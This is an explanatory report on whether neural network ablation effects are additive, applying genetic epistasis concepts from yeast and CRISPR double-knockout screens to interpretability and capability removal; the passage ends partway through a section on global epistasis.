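# Are neural network behaviors additive across components, and what does epistasis imply for removing a capability?

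## What does it mean for a network's behavior to be additive?

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights, not a person, so nobody knows in advance which part of a trained network does what. Researchers often find out by ablation, which means switching a part off and measuring how much worse the network does at some task. A network's behavior is additive across its parts if ablating them together lowers performance by the sum of the drops from ablating each one separately. If it doesn't, the parts interact. Geneticists had earlier found the same kind of interaction between genes, which they call epistasis.

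Whether effects add matters to anyone who wants to remove a capability from a model, such as knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. A simple method is to rank the parts by how much the capability drops when each is removed by itself, then remove the highest-ranked parts. This works if effects add. But if two parts can each sustain the capability alone, removing just one causes no drop, so both rank at the bottom.

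### Components and the residual stream

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block contains attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. The MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"; some papers say "feed-forward") handles each position separately. Each of its thousands of neurons takes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers and applies a nonlinear function to it. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The logits determine the probability that each token comes next.

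From here on, a component is any part of the network that a researcher can switch off on its own. It can be an attention head, a neuron, a whole MLP layer, a row of weights, or a learned feature, which is a pattern of activity that a separately trained model has identified.

No block overwrites the vector it receives. It computes an output and adds it on. In the notation of Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, with small changes, one layer does this:

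h = x + Attn(LN(x))
x′ = h + FFN(LN(h))

Here x is the vector entering the layer, Attn and FFN are the attention and MLP blocks, and LN is a normalization step that rescales the vector to a standard size before each block uses it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. The paper also points out that the heads inside one attention block add up in the same way. Textbooks describe the block as joining the heads' outputs end to end and multiplying by one large matrix, but cutting that matrix into one slice per head turns the product into a sum with one term per head. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and 3,072 neurons, so its sum includes 144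 head terms and 36,864 neuron terms.

Oskin writes a logit as an exact sum of each component's contribution and the token vector's direct contribution. That sum describes a single run, so it does not show that the model's behavior is additive. Removing a term at an early layer changes the later terms, because the later blocks then compute from a different input.

The note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* considers what happens when we add a vector v to the stream partway up. The later MLPs, normalization steps and attention heads respond nonlinearly to the change, so the state near the top is not the old state plus v or plus some simple function of v. The note also points out that even a network with no running total can be written as a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, with a weight of one on the last layer and zero on the rest. Being able to write a network as a sum therefore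 doesn't guarantee that its behavior is additive.

Behavior is nearly additive in the small transformers with attention heads but no MLPs that Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Their logits are, up to a rescaling, a sum of terms from the heads plus a term from the current token. If the experimenter also freezes each head's attention pattern, ablating a head subtracts every term that contains it. The effects of ablating two heads separately still may not add up to the effect of ablating both, because a path that runs through two heads in successive layers disappears when either is ablated, so the sum counts it twice. Adding MLPs removes this near-linearity. For example, Olsson and colleagues describe an MLP mechanism that normally relies on two heads but works reasonably well with one.

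### Switching a component off

A component has to output something, so ablation always means replacing its output. Three replacements dominate, and Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, set them out formally:

- Zero ablation puts zeros in place of the component's output.
- Mean ablation puts in the component's average output over some set of inputs.
- Resample ablation puts in the output that the component gave on another input, drawn at random.

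Nothing in training makes zero a neutral "off" value, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it "an arbitrary value to the model". A head's output typically has one part that stays much the same on every input and another that varies. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the variation. Its experiments still use zero ablation, as a deliberately aggressive test of what happens when a group of heads is removed entirely.

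The choice of replacement greatly affects how important a component appears. Li and Janson divide the harm from a replacement into deletion, which is the loss of the information the component carried about the input, and spoofing, which is the harm caused by the replacement value itself. That value may give later layers false information or push them into states that never occurred in training. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement that harms the model least. They tested it on indirect object identification, a standard task in which a sentence mentions Mary and John and has Mary hand something over, and the model should name John as the receiver. For the median component of GPT-2 small, the least harmful constant did 11.1 percent of the damage of zero ablation, 17.7 percent of the damage of resampling and 33.0 percent of the damage of mean ablation. Most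 of the damage measured by the usual methods is therefore spoofing. A measurement of how much a head matters means little without knowing what replaced the head's output, and any interaction computed from such measurements has the same problem.

The experimenter also needs a readout, a single number that stands for the behavior. The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a particular wrong one (John minus Mary). Loss is higher when the model gave less probability to the token that actually came next. Accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right. Different readouts can lead to different conclusions about the same ablation. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compares logit difference with the probability of the right answer on factual questions put to GPT-2 XL. The MLP outputs at the last token of the question's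 subject appear markedly more important when measured by probability. Whether effects add can also depend on the readout.

### Damage, the additive model and interaction

The damage D(S) is how far the readout falls (or, for loss, rises) when a set of components S is ablated together, so a positive number always means a worse model. Damage can also be negative, when ablation improves the readout. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits and switched off its units one by one. Removing one unit lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 percentage points but made the network 5.7 points better at recognizing fives.

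The additive model is a prediction about D. It assigns each component i one fixed number, dᵢ, and states that

D(S) = the sum of dᵢ over all i in S.

The simplest choice for dᵢ is the damage from ablating component i alone. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets. If the additive model is right, measuring the 144 heads individually is enough to predict the damage from ablating any of these sets.

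For two components, the error of this prediction is the pairwise interaction:

I(A,B) = D(AB) − D(A) − D(B)

D(AB) is the damage from ablating both. The pair is superadditive when I is positive, meaning the joint damage exceeds the sum of the single damages, and subadditive when I is negative. *Structure is not mechanism* (2026), a study of text and DNA models, uses the same formula and calls the result epistasis. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues prove that the joint effect of replacing any set of components equals the sum of the single effects plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more components. An additive model based on single-ablation damages assumes that these interaction terms are small or cancel out.

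Three toy cases show what the formula measures. In all three, components A and B each add 1 to a running total s, so s is 2 when the network is intact, 1 with either component ablated and 0 with both ablated. The cases differ only in how a later layer turns s into the output, and the intact network always outputs 1.

| Behavior | Output | D(A) | D(B) | D(AB) | I(A,B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of A and B | half of s | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
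| Either suffices | s, capped at 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Both needed | whatever part of s exceeds 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

In the first row, ablating A takes the output from 1 to 0.5, ablating B does the same, and ablating both takes it to 0, so the damages add exactly. In the second row, ablating either component alone leaves a total of 1, which still gives the capped output of 1. Only ablating both reduces the output, so I = 1 − 0 − 0 = +1. In the third row, ablating either component alone already takes the output to 0. Ablating the other does no further damage, so I = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

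All three networks add up A and B in the same way, so the interaction depends on the shape of the function applied to that sum. A straight line gives zero interaction, a curve that levels off gives a positive one, and a threshold gives a negative one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a general bound on the interaction between a component and all the routes that bypass it. The size of this interaction is at most the distance the component's output moves, times the distance the bypassing signal moves, times the greatest curvature of the downstream computation. The interaction is therefore zero if the downstream computation is a straight-line function.

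The second row can mislead someone who ablates components one at a time. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) applies the same logic to an OR gate and an AND gate inside a larger network. Corrupting one component at a time reveals the inputs of the AND gate but misses those of the OR gate, because corrupting either of the OR gate's inputs alone changes nothing. Starting from a corrupted run and restoring one component at a time instead finds the inputs of the OR gate and misses those of the AND gate.

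Real networks contain both kinds of interaction. Meyes and colleagues ablated pairs of units in their digit network and found that ablating some pairs together did more damage than the sum of the damage from ablating each unit alone. For one pair, the network still classified more than half of the sixes correctly after either single ablation, but it got those same sixes wrong when both units were ablated. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured a head whose removal lowers the logit difference by 0.05 in the intact model and by 0.31 after the group of heads that normally supplies the answer is removed, an interaction of +0.26. They also measured 36 pairs of heads in which one head passes information to the other, and all 36 interactions were negative.

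The measured interaction also depends on the strength of the ablation. *Structure is not mechanism* reports an interaction of +2.01 between two weight rows in DNABERT-2, a transformer trained on DNA sequences, under full ablation. The interaction was only +0.05 under partial suppression of the same rows.

### Signs and names

Two differences in vocabulary between genetics and ablation studies can reverse the meaning of a finding. The first is the sign of an interaction. Geneticists usually record what survives a knockout, such as how fast a colony grows, while ablation studies record what is lost. When two genes back each other up, knocking out both slows growth more than expected, so geneticists call the interaction negative. Two heads that back each other up have a positive I, because ablating both causes a larger loss than expected.

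The second is the word "redundancy", which Meyes and colleagues apply to superadditive pairs, where one unit covers for another. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, applies it to subadditive pairs. That study ablated pairs of learned features in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells, and the joint effects were about 0.74 times the sum of the separate effects. This usage is sensible, because if two features carry overlapping information, removing the second destroys less additional information. But removing each of those features alone did measurable harm, whereas removing a component with a full backup does none. In this report, "redundancy" always means that more than one component or pathway can sustain the same behavior, so that losing one does little.

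Meyes and colleagues modeled their ablations on neuroscience, where researchers damage brain tissue and observe which abilities suffer. Olsson and colleagues made the comparison with genetics before anyone had computed epistasis for pairs of weight rows. They ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads and described removing a head as "loosely similar to a genetic 'knockout' experiment". The similarity is loose because an organism with a knocked-out gene usually develops without it and may adjust along the way, while an ablated network keeps every other weight exactly as training left it. Their ablations also removed only one head at a time, like a single knockout. Geneticists learned to follow single knockouts with double knockouts, because only a double knockout can reveal that two genes compensate for each other's loss.

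How well do the damages from single ablations predict the damage from ablating many components at once, and what goes wrong when they predict it poorly? If components compensate for each other, does that protect a dangerous capability from unlearning, in which developers try to remove the capability by changing the model's weights while keeping its other capabilities?

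## How do geneticists find out whether two genes interact?

Geneticists disable two genes separately, then together, and compare the effect of the double knockout with the effect they would expect from the two single knockouts. Laboratories have done this for millions of pairs of yeast genes and thousands of pairs of human ones. The results show how common interactions are in one kind of system that nobody designed, and how easily an experiment can make genes appear to interact when they don't.

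### From masking to deviation

William Bateson coined the word "epistasis" in 1909. He and Reginald Punnett had crossed white-flowered pea plants and got purple offspring. When they crossed the purple plants with each other, they got about nine purple plants for every seven white ones, a ratio that no single gene could produce. *Clinical Implications of Digenic Inheritance and Epistasis in Primary Immunodeficiency Disorders* gives the modern explanation: two enzymes act one after the other to make the purple pigment, and a plant that lacks either enzyme has white flowers. Each purple parent had one working and one broken copy of the gene for each enzyme. Their offspring therefore had a 3/4 chance of inheriting at least one working copy of the first gene, and the same chance for the second. The chance of both was 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, so about 9/16 of the offspring were purple and the other 7/16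 were white.

If a plant already lacks one enzyme, breaking the gene for the other doesn't change its color. Bateson used "epistasis" for this kind of masking, in which one gene hides the effect of another. Losing one enzyme removes all the color and losing both removes no more, so the damage is subadditive.

In 1918 the statistician Ronald Fisher used the name "epistacy" for a broader idea, any statistical deviation from additivity (Chitra, Arnold and Raphael, 2025, *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis*). *eQTL Epistasis* points out that Bateson's definition gives the genes different roles, one acting and the other modifying, whereas Fisher's treats them alike. Fisher's definition also covers genes that back each other up, which Bateson's masking leaves out. The interaction I(A,B) that ablation studies compute follows Fisher's definition.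 It measures the size and direction of a deviation, but not the mechanism behind it.

### A pooled screen, step by step

Most recent work on human cells uses CRISPR, a gene-editing system that biologists adapted from bacteria. An enzyme, usually Cas9, cuts DNA where it matches a short piece of RNA called a guide. The cell repairs the cut, often with an error that disables the gene. *CRISPRing through time* (Banik and Coppé, 2026) explains that CRISPR displaced older methods because they needed a newly engineered protein for every target, while CRISPR needs only a new guide of about 20 letters.

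A pooled screen tests thousands of genes in one dish. Researchers start with a library of guides, with several for each gene because some work poorly. One early library covered 18,080 genes. They pack the guides into viruses that insert their DNA into a cell's genome, and they use so few viruses that most infected cells receive only one. Harle, Offord and colleagues (2025) used an average of 0.3 viruses per cell in *A compendium of synthetic lethal gene pairs*. If viruses land at random, about 74 percent of the cells receive none, and about 86 percent of the infected cells receive exactly one.

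The cells then grow together for weeks. A cell that has lost an important gene divides slowly or dies, so its descendants make up a shrinking share of the dish. Each cell passes its inserted guide on to its descendants, so the guide serves as a barcode. Researchers then extract DNA from the whole dish, sequence the guides and count them.

Geneticists turn counts into fitness by comparing each guide's abundance at the end with its abundance at the start. *High-performance CRISPR-Cas12a genome editing for combinatorial genetic screening* (Gier, Budinich and colleagues, 2020) used the base-2 logarithm of (final count + 1) / (initial count + 1), averaged over all guides for the same target. A guide that falls from 799 copies to 199, about a quarter of its initial abundance, scores −2. Because some screens produce larger changes than others, Harle and colleagues also rescaled the scores in each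 cell line so that harmless control constructs had a median of 0 and knockouts of known essential genes had a median of −1.

### Knocking out two genes at once

In a dual-guide screen, each virus carries two guides. Cutting DNA can harm a cell even where there is no gene to disable, so comparing a two-guide virus with an ordinary one-guide virus would be misleading. Harle and colleagues therefore paired every guide with a "safe-targeting" control, a guide that cuts DNA in a region with no known function. Cells given guides for gene A and a control, gene B and a control, or genes A and B all receive two cuts, so any extra harm in the last group comes from the combination of genes.

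In *Combinatorial CRISPR screen identifies fitness effects of gene paralogues*, Thompson, Ranzani and colleagues (2021) used a control guide that matches nothing in the human genome. This control accounts for the presence of a second guide but not for the harm from a second cut. Ablation studies face a similar problem when the replacement value itself does damage.

The predicted score for the double knockout is the sum of the two single scores. Because the scores are logarithms, adding them is the same as multiplying the surviving fractions, which is one of several possible rules for genes that do not interact. Suppose gene A with a control scores −0.2 and gene B with a control scores −0.3. The predicted score is then −0.5. If the double knockout scores −1.5, it is 1 lower than predicted.

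Thompson et al. and Harle et al. also plotted observed against predicted scores for all pairs, fitted a smooth curve, and measured each pair's distance from it. An interaction is then a departure from how typical pairs in the same screen behave, so a deviation common to all pairs doesn't count. Harle et al. called a pair a hit if its normalized distance averaged below −0.5 and it passed a statistical test that allows about one false positive in a hundred hits.

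A guide's position in the virus can also affect how well it works. Gier and colleagues found that 75 percent of their guides worked better in the first position than in the second, and corrected for this with a statistical model. Harle and colleagues instead put half of each gene's guides in each position. Esmaeili Anvar, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient gene knockout and genetic interaction screening*, built constructs with seven guides and found that guides in the last two positions worked poorly, even when they reversed the order. They settled on four guides per construct and included most constructs with the guides in two different orders.

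Paired guides can also become separated while researchers produce the virus or copy the DNA for sequencing. The researchers then count a double knockout in a cell that never had one. Gier and colleagues cite separation rates of 10 to 40 percent for earlier Cas9 systems. The rate in their own system was about 0.33 percent. That system uses a different enzyme, Cas12a, which needs much less repeated DNA between the guides.

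Even a careful design can turn up many doubtful interactions. Thompson and colleagues initially found 177 to 201 candidate pairs in each of three cell lines. In several of these pairs, losing one gene was already very harmful on its own, so a slightly more effective guide or a slightly stronger position could have produced the apparent interaction. Removing every pair with an individually essential gene eliminated more than two thirds of the candidates, leaving 40 to 57 per line. Some of the removed interactions may have been real, but the screen could not distinguish them from the effects of uneven knockouts. When they retested eight of the remaining pairs by growing edited and unedited cells side by side, 23 of 24 results across the three cell lines agreed with the screen.

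### How many pairs interact?

Only baker's yeast has a nearly complete map of genetic interactions. Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues (2016), in *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, tested most of the possible pairs of its roughly 6,000 genes. About 1,000 of these genes are essential, meaning that the cell dies without them, so for those the team used versions that work poorly at the temperature of the experiment. Robots mated yeast strains that each carried one mutation and selected offspring with both. Peters (2020), in *mSphere of Influence*, explains that software then measured the size of each colony from photographs, as a stand-in for fitness, and corrected for differences between plates and over time that could otherwise swamp the signal.

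Costanzo and colleagues built about 23 million double mutants and found about 550,000 negative and 350,000 positive interactions. *Analysing the yeast complexome* (Meldal, Pons and colleagues, 2021) gives the number of possible gene pairs as roughly 18 million. Costanzo's team built more mutants than that because it tested some pairs more than once, with different versions of the same gene. The team counted an interaction when a double mutant's fitness differed from the prediction by more than 0.08, on a scale where a normal strain scores 1, and the difference was statistically significant. By that standard, the average gene had a negative interaction with about 2 percent of the genes tested and a positive one with about 1 percent, so about 97 percent of pairs behaved as if the genes were independent.

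But essential genes have about five times as many interactions as other genes. Among pairs of essential genes whose proteins belong to the same complex (a group of proteins that bind together and work as a unit), 63 percent interact negatively. For someone trying to remove a capability, the overall average could therefore underestimate how often the relevant components interact. Those components all serve the same function, and in yeast, interactions are most common among genes that do.

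Two genes can interact negatively without backing each other up. The essential genes in these tests were weakened, not deleted, so many of the negative interactions mean only that a cell can tolerate one faulty part in a vital machine but not two. Positive interactions are even harder to interpret. *TheCellMap.org* (Usaj, Tan and colleagues, 2017) describes the textbook case, in which two genes encode parts of one nonessential complex. Deleting the first gene breaks the complex, so deleting the second does no further harm. But the vast majority of positive interactions connect genes that are neither in the same pathway nor related in function, and they tend to reflect broad effects on cell division or on how the cell maintains its proteins.

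Usaj and colleagues also checked whether deleting one gene sometimes damages the gene next to it on the chromosome, which would make some of the neighbor's interactions appear to belong to the deleted gene. They found that this might affect the results for 392 genes, fewer than 7 percent of those tested.

### Interactions among three genes

Kuzmin, VanderSluis and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Genetic Interactions*, extended the yeast work to triple mutants. They crossed 182 double mutants with about 1,200 strains that each carried one further mutation. They also screened the two single mutants corresponding to each double mutant, because identifying a three-gene interaction requires subtracting the effects of interactions between pairs of genes. They repeated each screen at least once.

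Of 195,666 triple mutants, 3,196 (about 1.6 percent) grew worse than predicted from the single and double mutants. The rate for pairs in the same experiment was 2.3 percent. Three-gene interactions were also about 25 percent weaker than two-gene ones. About two thirds of the three-gene interactions worsened an interaction that already existed between two of the genes, and the other third connected genes with no such interaction in the control screens. Kuzmin and colleagues estimated that they missed about 40 percent of true interactions and that about 20 percent of those they reported were false. When Chitra and colleagues used a different formula to recalculate 7,957 three-gene interactions from this and a later study by the same group, 12 percent changed sign.

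A set of three genes is somewhat less likely to interact than a pair, but there are about 2,000 times as many triples as pairs. Kuzmin and colleagues estimated that yeast has roughly 100 million negative three-gene interactions, over 100 times the number for pairs. They extrapolated from a small sample of double mutants, so the estimate is rough, though they consider it conservative.

Kuzmin and colleagues also estimated how small a yeast genome could be. Only about 20 percent of yeast genes are essential, but many of the rest are dispensable only as long as others remain. Accounting for pairwise interactions, they estimated that a minimal genome would need more than 70 percent of the genes. With three-gene interactions included, they expected that a yeast might need nearly all of its genes to grow without a substantial defect. Engineers who built a minimal bacterium had the same problem,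 and obtained a living cell only after resolving lethal combinations of genes that had each looked dispensable.

A list of single knockouts therefore greatly overstates how many genes a cell can lose at once. For the same reason, single ablations can understate how much of a network must be removed to eliminate a capability.

### Synthetic lethality and duplicated genes

The most extreme negative interaction is synthetic lethality, in which a cell survives the loss of either gene but dies when it loses both. Yeast has about 10,000 such pairs among its nonessential genes. Doctors can use synthetic lethality to treat cancer. If a tumor has lost one gene of a pair, a drug against the other will kill the tumor and spare healthy cells, which still have both.

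The best-known example involves the genes BRCA1 and BRCA2, which some breast and ovarian cancers have lost. Their proteins help repair DNA when both strands have broken. Tutuncuoglu and Krogan (2019), in *Mapping genetic interactions in cancer*, explain how drugs against another repair protein, PARP1, exploit this loss. PARP1 binds to damaged DNA, recruits other repair proteins and normally then detaches. The drugs stop the repair and trap PARP1 on the DNA, which leads to breaks in both strands when the cell copies its DNA. A healthy cell can repair these breaks with its BRCA proteins, but the tumor cell cannot, and it dies.

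PARP1 and the BRCA proteins do different jobs, so they are not interchangeable. The BRCA proteins repair the damage that follows when PARP1 fails. Part of that damage comes from the stuck PARP1 itself, so the drug does not have the same effect as removing PARP1.

Paralogs are a cleaner model of redundancy. They are copies of a single ancestral gene, and they often still do similar work. Thompson and colleagues tested 1,191 pairs of human genes, including 645 pairs of paralogs. The rest came mainly from earlier predictions and published reports of synthetic lethality. They found interactions in 105 pairs, 72 of which were paralogs. About 11 percent of the paralog pairs interacted, compared with 6 percent of the others. The paralogs that interacted also had more similar DNA sequences than those that did not, as one would expect if copies become less able to substitute for each other as they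 diverge.

One of these pairs was FAM50A and FAM50B, whose functions were unknown. About 4 percent of tumors in a large cancer database have lost FAM50B activity. Thompson and colleagues looked at single-knockout data from 275 cancer cell lines and found that lines with little or no FAM50B activity, which in effect already had the first knockout, depended much more on FAM50A.

Paralogs also explain a failure of single-knockout screens. MEK and ERK are proteins in a signaling chain that drives the growth of many cancers, and drugs that block MEK are an established treatment for some melanomas. Yet Esmaeili Anvar and colleagues note that single-knockout screens failed to identify either protein as critical for cancer growth. Each protein comes in two versions, made by two paralogous genes. A drug can block both versions at once, but a single knockout removes only one, and the other still carries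 the signal. The screens measured the effects of single knockouts correctly, but it would be a mistake to conclude from them that the cell doesn't need MEK.

### Passive backup and active compensation

Two different processes can produce the same superadditive result. In passive backup, both genes already do the job in the normal cell, and either one is enough. The second gene does not change when the first is lost. In active compensation, the cell responds to the loss, for example by raising the activity of a related gene that may have contributed little before the knockout.

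*Systematic triple-mutant analysis uncovers functional connectivity between pathways involved in chromosome regulation* reports what looks like active compensation. After deleting two yeast genes that help package DNA, ASF1 and CAC1, the researchers found that a protein called Rdh54 compensated for the loss and bound more strongly to the packaged DNA. They observed a change in where the existing protein acted, not in how much of it the cell made.

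Fitness measurements alone cannot distinguish passive from active backup, because in both cases the double knockout is much less fit than the single knockouts, which understate the genes' importance. Researchers have to measure the suspected backup before and after the first knockout. The difference matters because they can, in principle, find a passive backup by studying the intact cell, while an active one may become visible only after a knockout.

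Some melanomas carry a mutation that keeps the protein BRAF permanently switched on. Drugs against BRAF work at first, but Tutuncuoglu and Krogan explain that the tumor cells become resistant by reactivating the signaling chain that BRAF belongs to. Patients who also received a MEK blocker went longer before their cancer progressed. This resistance may come from cells that adjust to the drug or from a few already resistant cells that outgrow the rest, so it is ambiguous evidence of active compensation. But it shows that a removal can look successful soon after treatment and fail later.

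### Do interactions hold in other cells?

Geneticists grow human cells as cell lines, populations descended from one person's tissue that laboratories can keep alive indefinitely. If interactions were fixed properties of genes, a pair that interacts in one line would interact in the others. Often it does not:

| Screen | Tested | Interactions found | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, as described by Tutuncuoglu and Krogan | Pairs of 73 cancer genes in 3 lines | Not given | 10.5% shared between pairs of lines, none by all 3 |
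| Thompson and colleagues | 1,191 pairs in 3 lines | 105 | 27 in at least 2 lines, 9 in all 3 |
| Harle and colleagues | 472 pairs in 27 lines | 117 | 4 in 25 lines, none in all 27, more than half in only 1 to 5 |
| Esmaeili Anvar and colleagues, reanalyzing five screens | Paralog pairs in 21 cell-line screens | 388 | 26 in more than one study |

Some of this disagreement comes from the experiments rather than the cells. The five screens that Esmaeili Anvar and colleagues reanalyzed tested few of the same pairs, so many of the 388 hits could not have appeared twice. But laboratories disagree even on the same cell line. Harle and colleagues compared their hits with a database of earlier screens. For 14 pairs, an earlier screen of the same line had also found an interaction, but for 24 pairs it had not. They suggest several reasons, including different guides, growing times and statistical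 methods.

Sorting results into hits and misses also exaggerates the disagreement. The paralogs CNOT7 and CNOT8 were a hit in 25 of the 27 lines. The pair scored −0.455 in one of the remaining lines, just short of the −0.5 cutoff, and missed the statistical threshold in the other. These two misses don't show that the genes are independent in those lines.

Other differences are probably real. The paralogs SAR1A and SAR1B also interacted in 25 lines, but in the remaining two, losing just one of the genes was lethal, which suggests that its partner could not compensate there. GIT1 and GIT2 interacted in 12 lines, none of them melanomas. All nine of the interactions that Thompson and colleagues found in all three of their lines were between paralogs. Interactions between close duplicates seem to be the most consistent, while others vary more with what else the cell has lost or switched off. Harle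 and colleagues chose pairs that seemed likely to interact, so their hit rate of about 25 percent is weak evidence of how often human gene pairs interact in general.

### What carries over to neural networks

Several of these practices would improve ablation studies. To test whether two attention heads interact, an experimenter can also ablate each one together with an unrelated head, as geneticists pair each gene with a harmless cut. This control will show whether ablating any two heads pushes the network into an abnormal state. The experimenter should ablate the suspected partners together even if ablating either one alone has no effect. An interaction measured on one set of prompts in one model should also be tested on other prompts, in other models and in other training runs of the same design, because the cell-line results give good reason to expect that some interactions will not replicate.

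In other ways, networks are much easier to study than cells. A CRISPR guide may fail to cut, cut in the wrong place or disable a gene in only some cells. Ablating a head works every time and affects nothing else directly, so uneven knockouts, which cast doubt on many of the candidate pairs in Thompson and colleagues' screen, are not a problem. The experimenter can also undo the ablation, repeat it on the same network and test thousands of combinations without waiting 28 days for cells to grow. Replicates still matter, because the result can depend on the test questions and the replacement values.

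The harder problem is deciding what to ablate. A gene is a physical unit that the cell copies and uses, even if it has several functions. Attention heads and neurons are units that engineers chose before training, and training need not put one function in each. Networks also have no equivalent of paralogs. Geneticists can use shared ancestry to list a gene's likely backups, then rank them by sequence similarity. Researchers can look for heads with similar outputs, but they have no shared ancestry to narrow the search.

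Whether an interaction appears can depend on how finely a researcher divides the network into units. If two mechanisms that back each other up lie in the same MLP layer, ablating the whole layer removes both and shows a large effect with no sign of redundancy. Ablating the layer's neurons in separate groups could show that either mechanism alone is enough.

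## Does the answer depend on the scale of measurement?

Whether two components interact also depends on the scale used to measure their effects. The formula for I(A,B) assumes that the damages from non-interacting components add, whereas in the genetic screens the surviving fractions were assumed to multiply. The same data can show an interaction under one assumption and none under the other.

### Three rules for independence

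Geneticists use the name "neutrality function" for a rule that predicts a double mutant's fitness on the assumption that the two genes do not interact. Fuentes Valenzuela, Francois and Skotheim (2025), in *The Product neutrality function defining genetic interactions emerges from mechanistic models*, compared three such rules. If W is a yeast strain's growth rate divided by that of a normal strain, the rules are:

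- Additive: W(AB) = W(A) + W(B) − 1
- Product: W(AB) = W(A) × W(B)
- Minimum: W(AB) = the smaller of W(A) and W(B)

Under the additive rule, a mutation reduces growth by the same amount in every strain. Under the product rule, it reduces growth by the same percentage. Under the minimum rule, the slowest process in the cell limits its growth rate, so a smaller fault in another process has no effect on growth.

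Suppose the single mutants have fitness 0.8 and 0.7. The additive rule predicts 0.50 for the double mutant, the product rule 0.56 and the minimum rule 0.70. An actual fitness of 0.60 is 0.10 above the additive prediction, 0.04 above the product prediction and 0.10 below the minimum prediction. With the cutoff of 0.08 that Costanzo and colleagues used for yeast, the pair has a positive interaction under the additive rule, none under the product rule and a negative one under the minimum rule.

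The product prediction always exceeds the additive one by (1 − W(A)) × (1 − W(B)), here 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. For two mutations that each reduce growth by 5 percent, the gap is only 0.0025, so the choice of rule matters mainly when the single effects are large, as they often are in the yeast data on essential genes. *A self-consistent probabilistic formulation for inference of interactions* (Fernandez-de-Cossio, Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and Perera-Negrin, 2020) reports that, in those data, the additive and product rules disagreed on more than 44 percent of the pairs that at least one of them classified as interacting.

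Fuentes Valenzuela and colleagues tested which rule best predicts the fitness of double mutants in the large yeast screens. They subtracted predicted from observed fitness and grouped the pairs by the fitness of the healthier single mutant. When that mutant's fitness was 72 percent of normal, the median difference was −0.8 percent for the product rule, 9.8 percent for the additive rule and −16.8 percent for the minimum rule. The additive rule predicts too little growth and the minimum rule too much. The test favored the additive rule, because the researchers left out every pair for which it predicts a negative growth rate.

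Individual pairs vary widely around these medians, so the product rule is often wrong about a particular pair even though it is right about the typical one. At the same fitness level, the middle half of the differences fell within a range 8 to 10 percent wide, depending on the rule.

A simple model of cell growth suggests why the product rule works. In the model, metabolism supplies building blocks and translation assembles them into proteins. If one process is impaired, the cell shifts resources toward it. When the two processes start out equally efficient, halving the efficiency of one lowers fitness to 2/3, and halving both lowers it to 1/2. The product rule predicts 0.44 for halving both, which is closer than the additive rule's 0.33 or the minimum rule's 0.67. If the cell cannot shift resources, halving either process lowers fitness to 1/2 and halving both does no more harm, as the minimum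 rule predicts. The best rule therefore depends on how a system responds to damage, so the rule that works for yeast may not work for a neural network.

Fuentes Valenzuela and colleagues also argue that a good neutrality function should classify most pairs as non-interacting, because biologists know from other evidence that most genes have distinct jobs. Researchers know much less about what most network components do, so they have less reason to choose a scale on that basis.

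### Logarithms and mixed scales

Genes that follow the product rule have additive effects on log fitness, as in the CRISPR screens, because log(W(A) × W(B)) = log W(A) + log W(B).

Mixing the two scales causes errors. Chitra and colleagues describe a common "chimeric" formula that multiplies the single mutants' fitnesses to predict the double mutant's fitness, then subtracts that prediction from the observed value: W(AB) − W(A) × W(B). A fully multiplicative formula would divide the observed fitness by the prediction. For pairs, the two formulas always agree on the sign of the interaction, because the difference is positive exactly when the ratio exceeds 1.

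For three genes, the multiplicative and chimeric formulas can give interactions of opposite sign. Suppose every single mutant has fitness 0.8, every double mutant 0.4 and the triple mutant 0.05. The multiplicative formula predicts 0.4³ / 0.8³ = 0.125 for the triple mutant, so the three-gene interaction is negative. The chimeric formula starts from 0.8³ and adds a correction of (0.4 − 0.64) × 0.8 for each of the three pairs, for a prediction of −0.064. Fitness can't fall below zero, so the interaction under this formula is positive, and would be even if the triple mutant were dead.

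In simulations by Chitra and colleagues, the formulas gave opposite signs for about 28 percent of three-way interactions, 43 percent of four-way interactions and 48 percent of five-way interactions. When they applied the multiplicative formula to the yeast data, they found nearly 500 negative three-gene interactions that the original studies had not reported. Someone who predicts a network's accuracy by multiplying and then subtracts that prediction from the measured accuracy would make the same mistake.

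### Global epistasis

Proteins are a well-studied case where the right scale is unknown. Researchers make thousands of variants of one protein, each with a different combination of mutations, and measure a property such as how tightly each variant binds a target. Under global epistasis, the effects of mutations add up on a hidden scale, and a single curve converts the total into the measured property.

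Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, used an S-shaped curve:

y = L + (U − L) / (1 + e^(−s))

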